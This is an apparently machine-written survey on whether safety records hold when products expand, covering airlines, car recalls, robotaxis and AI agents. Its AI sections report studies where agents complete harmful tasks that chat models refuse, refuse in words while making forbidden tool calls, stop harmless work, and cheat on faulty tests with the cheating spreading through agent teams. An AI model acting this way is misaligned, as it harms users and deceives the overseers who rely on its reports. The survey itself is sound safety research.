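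A fleet that grows faster reaches its horizon sooner. Suppose the horizon is five times past use. After one clean year, a fleet of constant size would take five years to reach it. If the firm instead adds cars at a steady rate from the start, total use grows with the square of time, and the fleet would take about 1.45 years. After five clean years of this steady growth, the horizon would be 7.2 years away, but doubling the rate of production at that point would cut this to 5.8 years. A regulator could limit growth by requiring the horizon to stay longer than the time the regulator needs to review new evidence.

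But the result depends heavily on the confidence the assessor starts with. For 95% confidence, starting at 92% gives a horizon of five times past use, starting at 82% gives a horizon equal to past use, and starting at 50% gives one-fifth of it. The firm wants the starting figure to be high, and the people near the first cars bear the risk if it is wrong, so a rule based on this method would need outsiders to check that figure.

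Strong evidence from before road testing can also reduce the number of miles needed to show that the death rate meets a target, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues argued in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million miles instead of the 275 million. Few assessors could justify that much confidence in a new design.

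A single mishap also destroys the confidence this method provides, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, and the early months of operating more ambitious vehicles. A large fleet of ordinary cars will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. AI agents have already misbehaved in many ways, so nobody could apply the method to misbehaviour in general. It might still work for a specific disaster that hasn't happened yet, if the assessor has good grounds for the starting number.

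### Three ways a record misleads

All of these calculations assume that the product and its use stay the same, and that someone notices and reports every event that counts.

**The product changes.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Suppose a car drives a million miles without an injury crash but gets a new version every 50,000 miles. The upper limit on its injury crash rate is 3 per million miles if all the miles are pooled, but 60 per million if only the latest version's 50,000 miles count. Waymo mostly pools its releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and it evaluates each new release separately before using it. Bishop and colleagues would accept older miles if the firm showed convincingly that its changes hadn't made the system less safe. GPT-6.1 Astra showed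 that AI companies can't assume an update is at least as safe as the version before it.

**The new domain has different hazards.** A system can be safer than people overall but much more dangerous than they are in a rare condition. The figures below are invented and show crashes per million miles.

| | Clear roads | Snow | City with 1% of miles in snow | City with 20% of miles in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
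| Human drivers | 4 | 20 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Self-driving system | 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 20.8 |

In the first city, the system has about half as many crashes as people do, even though it is five times as dangerous as they are in snow. If the company moves it to the second city because of that record, the system will have nearly three times as many crashes as people do there. The first city's record might not show the danger, because a million miles there would include only 10,000 in snow, and the system would have a 37% chance of driving those without a crash.

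An average can hide differences between types of crash, though Waymo's results are all improvements. It has 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. Its published comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get little snow, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about driving in either condition. Littlewood and Strigini warned that testing a program in one environment couldn't predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the two. Driving more miles in the old domain doesn't help measure that difference.

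**Events go unreported.** If people report only a fraction d of harmful events, the upper limit on the rate of harm after n tasks with no reports is 3/(d × n) rather than 3/n. For an agent that completes a million tasks without a complaint, the limit is 3 per million if users report every harmful event, but 300 per million if they report one in a hundred. A self-driving car's sensors detect most collisions, and US rules require its operator to report them, but someone whose AI agent has given their address to a stranger may never find out and so can't report it.

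Unreported human crashes can also distort a comparison, but they make a new product look worse than it is, whereas unreported incidents involving the product make it look better. US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to include them. Without that adjustment, the rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and a developer would need about 1.2 million miles without an injury crash to match it, instead of 800,000.

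## Experiments on whether AI safety carries over to new abilities

Laboratory experiments can separate a model's safety from the conditions it happens to meet in use. Some test whether a model that behaves safely as a chatbot also behaves safely as an agent. These results matter most to users of the new product. Other experiments train a model for something new and then check its old behaviour, which matters most to people who already use the older product.

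### The same request to a chatbot and an agent

AI companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, mostly through written conversations. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse when they control a web browser. They prepared 100 harmful tasks in two versions. For example, a chatbot might be asked to draft a fraudulent email, and a browser agent to write and send it. Without any tricks to get past its restrictions, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as an agent. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%, so a large drop in refusals wasn't inevitable, even for models of that time.

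*AgentHarm* (2024) found smaller gaps on 76 tasks that had similar but not identical chat versions. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same 52 harmful prompts, first as chatbots and then as agents that controlled a computer through typed commands. The agents were also instructed to try their best and not give up easily, so some of the extra harm may have come from those instructions rather than from the computer access.

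*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. The models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of harmful requests in chat, but between 9.6% and 79.4% when told to carry out the same requests with a tool. In every row of the table below, a higher figure is worse.

| Study | Model | What the figure counts | As a chatbot | As an agent |
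|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o | Harmful tasks attempted | 12% | 74% |
| *AgentHarm* | GPT-4o | Harmful tasks not refused | 27% | 50% |
| *AgentHarm* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful tasks not refused | 5% | 11% |
| Tian and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | Harmful tasks completed | 4% | 21% |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Harmful tasks completed | 10% | 44% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests not refused | 6% | 90% |
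| Rodríguez and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B | Harmful requests not refused | 7% | 22% |

Chat results were also a poor guide to how much safer one model would be than another as an agent. Two of the models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, refused 99.8% and 96.8% of the requests in chat. With tools, they refused 79.4% and 29.5%. The gap between them was 3 percentage points in chat and about 50 with tools.

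A model can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out with a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether six leading models could be led to misuse simulated tools for work in fields such as finance and law. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 7% of its written refusals. A check of only the written replies would have counted all of these cases as safe.

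Claude also had the best overall score. Under neutral instructions, it made no forbidden call in 80% of the misuse attempts, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools at all in 74% of its attempts. When Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at cases with at least one tool call, every model stayed within the rules just 11% to 24% of the time. A high score that comes from not acting may not last, because companies that sell agents want them to act more.

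### Software and screens

Developers can turn a model into an agent without retraining it by putting it in a *harness*, software that supplies instructions and tools and lets the model work through several steps. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models in five harnesses designed for scientific research, with 50 harmful chemistry requests for each combination. A request counted as a failure if any of three tries produced a harmful answer.

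GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of direct requests by itself and on 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent. Inside another harness, STELLA, it did no worse than by itself. So a model's safety can depend on which company's agent it runs in. Newer models were less affected. DrugAgent added 46 percentage points to the failure rate of GPT-5.5, 18 to that of GPT-5.6-Luna and none to that of GPT-6-Luna. But GPT-6-Luna was weaker in a harness when an automated attacker kept rewording its requests in response to the model's answers. The attacker succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the five harnesses.

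Many agents use computers through screenshots. Tian and colleagues tested their nine models on another 52 harmful tasks, once with typed commands and once with screenshots and a mouse. Four models refused more often with screenshots and five refused less often, so moving from text to images did not weaken refusals in general. All nine completed fewer tasks with screenshots, often because they clicked on the wrong things. GPT-5's completion rate fell from 42% to 21%, while its refusal rate rose only from 56% to 60%. Much of the protection came from the models' lack of skill with screens, so it will weaken as they improve.

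The danger may also be visible only on the screen. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which nothing in the user's request revealed the harm. When the researchers added one sentence to the request describing the hazard, general-purpose models took the harmful action in 1% to 22% of cases. Without the sentence, the rate was 16 to 81 percentage points higher. These models usually avoided a danger when told about it, but often failed to recognize it from the pages they were using. Two models built specifically for computer use mostly ignored the added sentence and still took the harmful action in 51% and 72% of cases.

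None of these experiments used speech, so they provide no evidence about whether a model that refuses a typed request would also refuse a spoken one.

### Why a refusal can fail to carry over

Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence that models still recognise harmful requests when they have tools. From the models' internal activity, the researchers could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones only slightly less accurately than in chat. With tools, however, a request had to appear more harmful before the models refused it. They let through many requests that registered internally as mildly harmful, which they refused in chat.

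The researchers altered the setting one step at a time to find out what caused the change. Telling the models that they were agents had no consistent effect. Showing them the relevant tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to answer in ordinary prose. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate was 94% in plain chat, 40% with the tools in view and 10% when it was told to use them.

Kumar and colleagues got a different result in the earlier browser experiments. Chatbots given dummy tools refused about as reliably as before, and putting a long web page before the request weakened refusals only in Gemini 1.5. Kumar and colleagues suspect that companies had already included tool calls in their safety training, but not full browser use. If so, refusals carry over less well to settings that don't resemble the safety training. That would explain why the two sets of results differ,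 but neither group had access to the companies' training data to check.

### Repairs and their costs

The easiest fix is to remind the model to be careful. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five downloadable models 384 harmful requests each, in matched versions with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Safety reminders in the instructions lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

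Gupta and colleagues also strengthened a pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies refusal. This nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths that also stopped the models from using tools for harmless requests or made their writing worse. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from a small pilot that tested whether training models on written refusals would make their tool use safer. In three cases it did, and the models still handled harmless requests properly. But the same training made Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stop using tools for harmless requests too.

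Caution can also make commercial models less useful. In the *SEAM* tests, Claude Opus 5 stopped partway through 24% to 33% of the harmless tasks. A customer who wants the work done may switch to a less careful product.

Outside controls don't depend on the model's judgement. Cartagena and Teixeira used software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but the share of cases in which private data reached the written reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of separate safeguard, but it works only for actions that someone has thought to forbid. AI monitors that look for misconduct more generally were less dependable. Those that Tian and colleagues tested were right 77% of the time on average.

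### What new training does to old behaviour

Putting a model in a harness doesn't change the model, so the chatbot built on it stays as safe as it was. Retraining the model is riskier for the chatbot's users, because a model's skills and refusals depend on the same *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, adjusts the weights to improve performance on those examples. If none of them calls for a refusal, nothing in the process preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

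In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from about 6% to about 32%. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that language models also lost some of their safety when developers trained them to handle images. Adding a small set of safety examples during or after that training restored much of the lost safety and barely affected the models' usefulness.

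Training on agent tasks can do similar damage. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models became more willing to carry out harmful tasks after training on agent examples that looked harmless. This happened across several models and kinds of task. Starting a model's reply with suitable words made it refuse again, so the model could still refuse after the training but no longer did so by default.

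*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models trained on different sets of agent examples, some of which included deliberately harmful actions and some of which were entirely benign. All the models did worse by about the same amount on tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, did not fall. A company that tracked only its model's abilities would have missed this decline, and removing harmful examples from the training data would not have prevented it. The training data did affect how often the models misbehaved as agents, so this misbehavior seems to have a different cause.

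Even a small loss of safety can matter in a widely used product. If a chatbot refuses 98% of harmful requests instead of 99%, it answers twice as many of them. The company can protect its chatbot's users by keeping the old model in the chatbot and using the retrained one only for the agent, but then it has to maintain and monitor two models. If it uses the retrained model for both, it needs to repeat the chatbot's safety tests after the agent training, including those the old model passed easily.

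### From one agent to many

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent may assign work to others. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six models that could pass harmful tasks to a subordinate agent. All six were less likely to refuse outright when the subordinate had tools. Claude's outright refusal rate fell from 71% to 33%, though it never passed on a task in a harmful form.

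Agents can also do worse in a team when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents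 could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

Teams gave more weight to cost than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those of single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one team task therefore did not guarantee a good result on another.

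Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did. Adjusting for those three behaviours shrank the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news task less well. Part of the difficulty is that people usually want an agent to stick to its assigned job, and one that rewrote its colleagues' work uninvited could cause other problems.

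Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This required no retraining, so a company could adopt it fairly easily. The experiments tested only Claude models, and the remedy only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

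Cheating can also spread through a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. When working alone, 7% of agents running on the model GPT-5.6-Luna cheated. When agents saw a shared record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of them cheated too.

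Catching the cheat didn't undo its influence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat. Agents could also carry the habit to a new problem. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, so starting new agents between tasks may be an easy way to reduce the risk.

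Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent whose role was to cheat. Three rounds after cheating first spread to other agents, 30% were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Cheating sometimes started for reasons other than teamwork. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated. Models differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in a company's own teams.

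### From the laboratory to released products

Many of these experiments used small, downloadable models, often with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Companies usually retrain a model before releasing it as an agent, and add filters and monitors that outside researchers can't fully reproduce. The results for GPT-6-Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that a failure common in one model can be rare in another.

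The rates also describe what models do after someone has made a harmful request or set up a difficult situation. To work out how much harm a product causes, a company would need to know how often such requests occur. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a rise in compliance from 4% to 21% means a rise from 4 to 21 harmful completions per million requests. The agent would be about five times as dangerous per request as the chatbot if people made the same requests of both. They may not, because the agent's ability to act makes it more useful to a criminal.

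OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The effect of an expansion on a chatbot that people already use is harder to isolate. A company may change the training data, the safety training and the filters all at once between releases, so comparing two releases can't show what the agent training did. A better experiment would be to build two versions of the same model, one with agent training and one without, give both the company's full safety training, and run the chatbot's safety tests on each. This would be expensive for a large model, and only the company could do it on its own product.

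## Statistical studies of firms that grew or diversified

Experiments on AI models leave out the managers, staff and budgets of the company that runs them. Researchers have studied how these affect safety mostly in airlines and manufacturing, where US regulators have counted accidents and recalls for decades. Airlines are especially useful to study because the US government began deregulating their routes and fares in 1978, and dozens of new airlines started flying.

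### New airlines' first five years

The US General Accounting Office's *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared 79 airlines in their first five years with more established ones over 1990–94. The new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, and the established ones had 0.36. For incidents, which are less serious events such as engine malfunctions, the rates were 8.1 and 5.4.

The accident figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the new airlines had only 13 accidents. Most of their departures were commuter flights in small aircraft, which had a higher accident rate than large-aircraft flights among established airlines. At the established airlines' rates for the same mix of flights, the new airlines would have had about 9.5 accidents, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in six. Among airlines with large aircraft, the gap was much wider, with an accident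 rate of 1.35 for new airlines and 0.30 for established ones. The new airlines' rate is based on only four accidents, but if these airlines had been as safe as the established ones, the chance of four or more accidents would have been only about 1%.

The timing of incidents suggests that growth may have been part of the problem. New commuter airlines started at about the same rate as established ones, 5.8 incidents per 100,000 departures, reached 11.6 in their third year and then improved. If inexperience were the whole explanation, their first year should have been the worst. At new airlines with large aircraft, the rate more than tripled between the first and second years, though it followed no steady pattern afterwards. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain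 aircraft. They were guessing, as they hadn't noticed the pattern until GAO showed it to them.

The FAA also took about eight times as many enforcement actions per departure against new airlines with large aircraft as against established ones. But it inspected them about three times as often, so it had more chances to find violations. Per inspection, it took about two and a half times as many actions.

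More than half of the new airlines had no incidents, and GAO warned against concluding that new airlines were unsafe. Its figures support monitoring new airlines closely more than they support barring them from flying.

### Why studies of new airlines disagree

Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 new entrants with 20 established airlines over 1982–85. According to *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage 1999), they could not show that the entrants were less safe, and they found weak signs that entrants spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near midair collisions. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins 1989) covered similar years and found that the risk of death per flight was twelve times as high on new entrants as on the long-established trunk airlines.

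In *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) reviewed these studies and two others. Oster and Zorn found that entrants had about four times the established airlines' rate of fatal accidents. Evans, after adjusting for other differences, found that entrants had less than half the established airlines' rate of all accidents. Savage later made a simpler comparison for 1991–95.

| Study | Years | What it counts | New airlines' rate compared with established ones |
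|---|---|---|---|
| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents | No significant difference |
| Evans | 1971–87 | All accidents, adjusted | 0.4 times |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents | 4 times |
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Risk of death per flight | 12 times |
| GAO | 1990–94 | All accidents | 1.7 times |
| Savage | 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents | 1.5 times |

How safe new airlines of the 1980s appear, compared with established ones, depends largely on whether a study counts all accidents or only fatal ones. Fatal crashes were so rare that a few of them decided the result. Of the 19 new airlines that Barnett and Higgins studied, only three had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash. But new airlines may have had worse accidents without having more of them. Oster and Zorn found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at new airlines and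 0.16 at trunk airlines, which would fit with less experienced crews.

Researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Braniff and Continental as entrants because they had re-emerged from bankruptcy. They classed Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, although both had previously flown within a single state. World Airlines had run charter flights for years before it began scheduled services, so it was an experienced firm entering a new domain, but studies of fatal accidents grouped it with the start-ups. It had two accidents in 1981–85 and made so few flights that its rate was 51 per million departures. No other airline in Rose's data exceeded 12.5.

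Economic theory doesn't settle which result to expect. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, point out that a new firm may have inexperienced managers but may also overspend on safety to build a reputation. Evans thought regulators might have watched the newcomers more closely. The answer may also have changed over time, because different airlines had replaced most of the 1980s entrants by the 1990s. GAO and Savage agree about the later group, but their results are not independent because they used overlapping years and airlines.

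Even if new airlines were more dangerous, keeping them out could have caused more deaths. Savage estimated that 1.3 fewer people a year would have died if established airlines had flown the new airlines' routes. He also estimated that deregulation as a whole saved 200 to 300 lives a year, because people flew instead of driving when flights became cheaper and more frequent. A safety requirement that protects a new product's users can harm other people if it leaves them with a more dangerous alternative.

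### Profits and accidents

Expansion often loses money at first, which could leave less to spend on safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the profits of 35 large US airlines with their accident rates in the following year, using data from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

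The link between profit and safety may exist because good managers are better at both making money and preventing accidents. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with itself in better and worse years, and the link became stronger. Savage suggested another explanation, which is that before deregulation, the period that supplied about three-quarters of the data, profitable airlines may have been able to replace old aircraft with safer jets sooner. If so, profits paid for better technology, and the study provides less evidence about whether losses lead to neglect.

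The link between lower profits and more incidents was clearest at smaller airlines. Among the smallest airlines in Rose's sample, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. A large company may therefore be able to absorb a loss-making expansion that would strain a small one. However, Rose measured profits rather than expansion, and by the same reasoning a profitable expansion could make a firm safer.

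Airlines also gain experience as they grow. An airline that had flown 2.5 billion more miles than another reported 63% fewer incidents, other things being equal. So a growing airline could be more dangerous while it trains its new crews and safer once they have flown for some years.

### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-cost airline, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. According to GAO, FAA inspectors found 35 violations at the airline in October 1994. One aircraft had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line, and another had flown with broken cargo door locks. ValuJet paid an $8,500 fine for those two violations. The inspectors found another 58 violations in September 1995.

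Through the end of 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above the average for new airlines with large aircraft, but the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as the others. A special review that began in February 1996 had produced 130 findings by 6 May. Five days later, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board.

ValuJet agreed in June to stop flying. When it resumed on 30 September, the FAA let it start with up to nine aircraft and add up to six more over the following days. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports this kind of cap on growth, but the FAA imposed it only after the crash.

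In its safety review that September, the FAA acknowledged that its inspection system treated new and established airlines alike, and it recommended closer surveillance of new ones for at least five years. GAO's 1999 report *Aviation Safety* describes inspections that the FAA had redesigned to look at how an airline manages safety as a whole, rather than only spot-checking for violations. A 2005 GAO report found that the FAA was also using data on trends and problems to choose extra inspections for airlines outside the group of older major carriers.

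One crash can't show that rapid growth makes airlines dangerous. Southwest also grew from a newcomer into a major airline, and ValuJet had other possible weaknesses, including its heavy use of outside contractors for maintenance. But the case shows that useful warnings can appear long before a disaster. The FAA had evidence of serious violations 19 months before the crash, and a rule linking ValuJet's fleet size to its inspection results could have slowed its growth then.

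### Busy factories and wider product ranges

*Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* (Shah, Ball and Netessine, 2017) matched seven years of production data from North American car assembly lines with recalls. It examined whether recalls were related to two kinds of variety, the number of factory-installed options and the number of models built on each line, and to how close the plant was to full capacity.

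Four more options were associated with two additional manufacturing-related recalls, which cost carmakers $46.2 million over the period. Running a plant above 100% of its capacity was associated with more than eight additional recalls, which cost $167 million. Building more models on a line was associated with more recalls only when the plant was also busy. This fits the earlier calculation about safety staff, in which a second product made the first more harmful only because the team hadn't grown.

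Netessine gave a likely explanation in INSEAD Knowledge's *Avoiding the Damage of Product Recalls*: plants that exceed their capacity rely on overtime and temporary workers, and people on a rushed line have less time to notice a fault. Each 5% increase in the use of a plant's capacity was associated with 13.6% more manufacturing recalls. A busier plant also makes more cars, which gives drivers more chances to discover a defect, but 5% more cars seems too few to explain 13.6% more recalls. Netessine also wrote that switching to a single model could cut a plant's recalls by as much as 74%, which is hard to reconcile with the published finding that the number of models made no difference by itself.

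*Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* (Thirumalai and Sinha, 2011) found a similar association in recalls from 2002 to 2005, which were more likely at firms that focused on research and sold a broader range of products. But a firm with more products is more likely to have a recall even if each product is just as safe. If every product has a 5% chance of a recall in a given year, a firm with two products has about a 10% chance of at least one recall, and a firm with 20 has a 64% chance. To show that breadth makes devices more dangerous, a study would have to link it to more recalls per product or per patient treated.

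Thirumalai and Sinha found that recalls became less likely as device makers gained experience with them, and took this as a sign of learning. On average, investors did not significantly punish the firms for recalls, so pressure from the stock market may do little to prevent them.

Safety failures can also affect later product development. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied drug firms whose attention swings between safety and innovation. Ball, Macher and Stern, in *Failures and Innovation*, used 13 years of US data to examine how recalls affect device makers' later products. Stern, in *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, found that a firm's own recalls slowed its development of new products, while its competitors' recalls sped it up. If launches cause recalls and recalls then delay launches, the two effects can partly cancel out in the data, so a simple comparison of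 launches with recalls could miss the danger that launches pose.

### Why more recalls can mean less harm

A recall is a decision to remove or repair a product, so the number of recalls depends on three things:

recalls = defects × share of defects the firm finds × share of those it acts on.

If an expansion distracted a firm's safety staff, they might find fewer defects, and the firm's recall count could fall as its products became more dangerous. Suppose one firm has 10 defects in its products, finds all of them and issues recalls for eight. Another has 12, finds nine and issues recalls for six. The second firm has fewer recalls but leaves six defects in use, compared with two at the first.

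Managers have considerable discretion over recalls. Today's Medical Developments (2018) describes a study in which some device managers hesitated to recall a product until they understood the root cause of the defect, because waiting can reduce the firm's costs. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that Mukherjee and Sinha found that a firm's size and the breadth of its product range were associated with overreacting or underreacting to problems. Breadth may therefore affect how readily a firm recalls a product as well as how many defects it has, which complicates the finding that device makers with broader ranges have more recalls.

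Voluntary reports of near misses have the same weakness. Between 1968 and 1971, the US government gave people who reported near collisions in the air immunity from penalties. According to McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (1991), reports rose from 559 in 1965 to 2,230 in 1968. They fell from 1,350 to 231 in the year after the immunity ended. The risk of a near collision is very unlikely to have dropped by 83% in a year, so many people must have stopped reporting them.

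In Rose's airline data, international flights had only 1% to 5% of the incidents expected for similar domestic flights, probably in part because regulators were less likely to learn about events abroad. Accidents that kill someone or badly damage an aircraft are much harder to hide, so they are a more reliable measure, but there are far fewer of them.

### Growth, new domains and older products

None of these studies compares an older product's rate of harm before and after an expansion with the same rates at similar firms that didn't expand. A researcher would make that comparison to learn whether the expansion harmed the older product. Suppose an expanding firm's older product goes from 10 harmful events per million uses to nine, while similar products at other firms go from 10 to seven. The older product has become safer, but without the expansion it might have had two fewer harmful events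 per million uses.

Most studies of new airlines can't show how expansion affects the safety of a firm's existing services, because a start-up has none. They also tend to mix growth with entry into new domains. ValuJet grew by adding more of the same kind of service, whereas World moved from charter to scheduled flights. Evans came closest to separating the two, finding that entrants' accident rates were about the same whether or not the group included airlines that had previously flown charters or within one state. This is mildly reassuring about experienced firms entering a related domain, but the figures cover each airline as a whole and don't isolate the services it already ran.

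The FAA grouped different kinds of expansion together. In 1986, GAO reported on 27 airlines the FAA had picked for in-depth inspection because of significant deficiencies. One trait the FAA noticed in this group was a recent major change in operations, which could mean new routes, a larger fleet or new types of aircraft. Adding aircraft of any type strains staff and maintenance, but an unfamiliar type also brings unfamiliar hazards. Adding a new type might therefore need different safeguards from adding more of a familiar one.

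Shah and colleagues separated volume from variety, and their results suggest that combining the two is worse than variety alone. But they don't report separate effects for recalls of a plant's older models and recalls of the models it added. Rose followed the same airlines for years, which is the right approach for studying an older product, but looked at changes in profit instead of moves into new domains.

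The most direct evidence that expansion can draw safety work away from existing operations concerns the airline regulator, the FAA. The number of large jet airlines in the US rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, and the FAA had to certify the new ones while its staff was shrinking. Moses and Savage cite an estimate that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone, which affected established airlines as well as new ones. Even so, large airlines had 36% fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Better aircraft and air traffic control were making flying safer throughout, so the missed inspections may still have made it less safe than it would otherwise have been.

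## Robotaxis that moved to new cities and freeways

Waymo publishes the crash rate of its existing service during its expansion into new domains. The studies of airlines and factories lacked an equivalent figure. The company opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by 2024. It began offering freeway trips in November 2025 and entered more southern cities soon afterwards. Two other robotaxi companies, Cruise and Tesla, also expanded, but outsiders know much less about how far their cars drove.

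### The record on city streets

Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers on similar streets. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Three of Waymo's crashes seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

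Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first large comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

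The most independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

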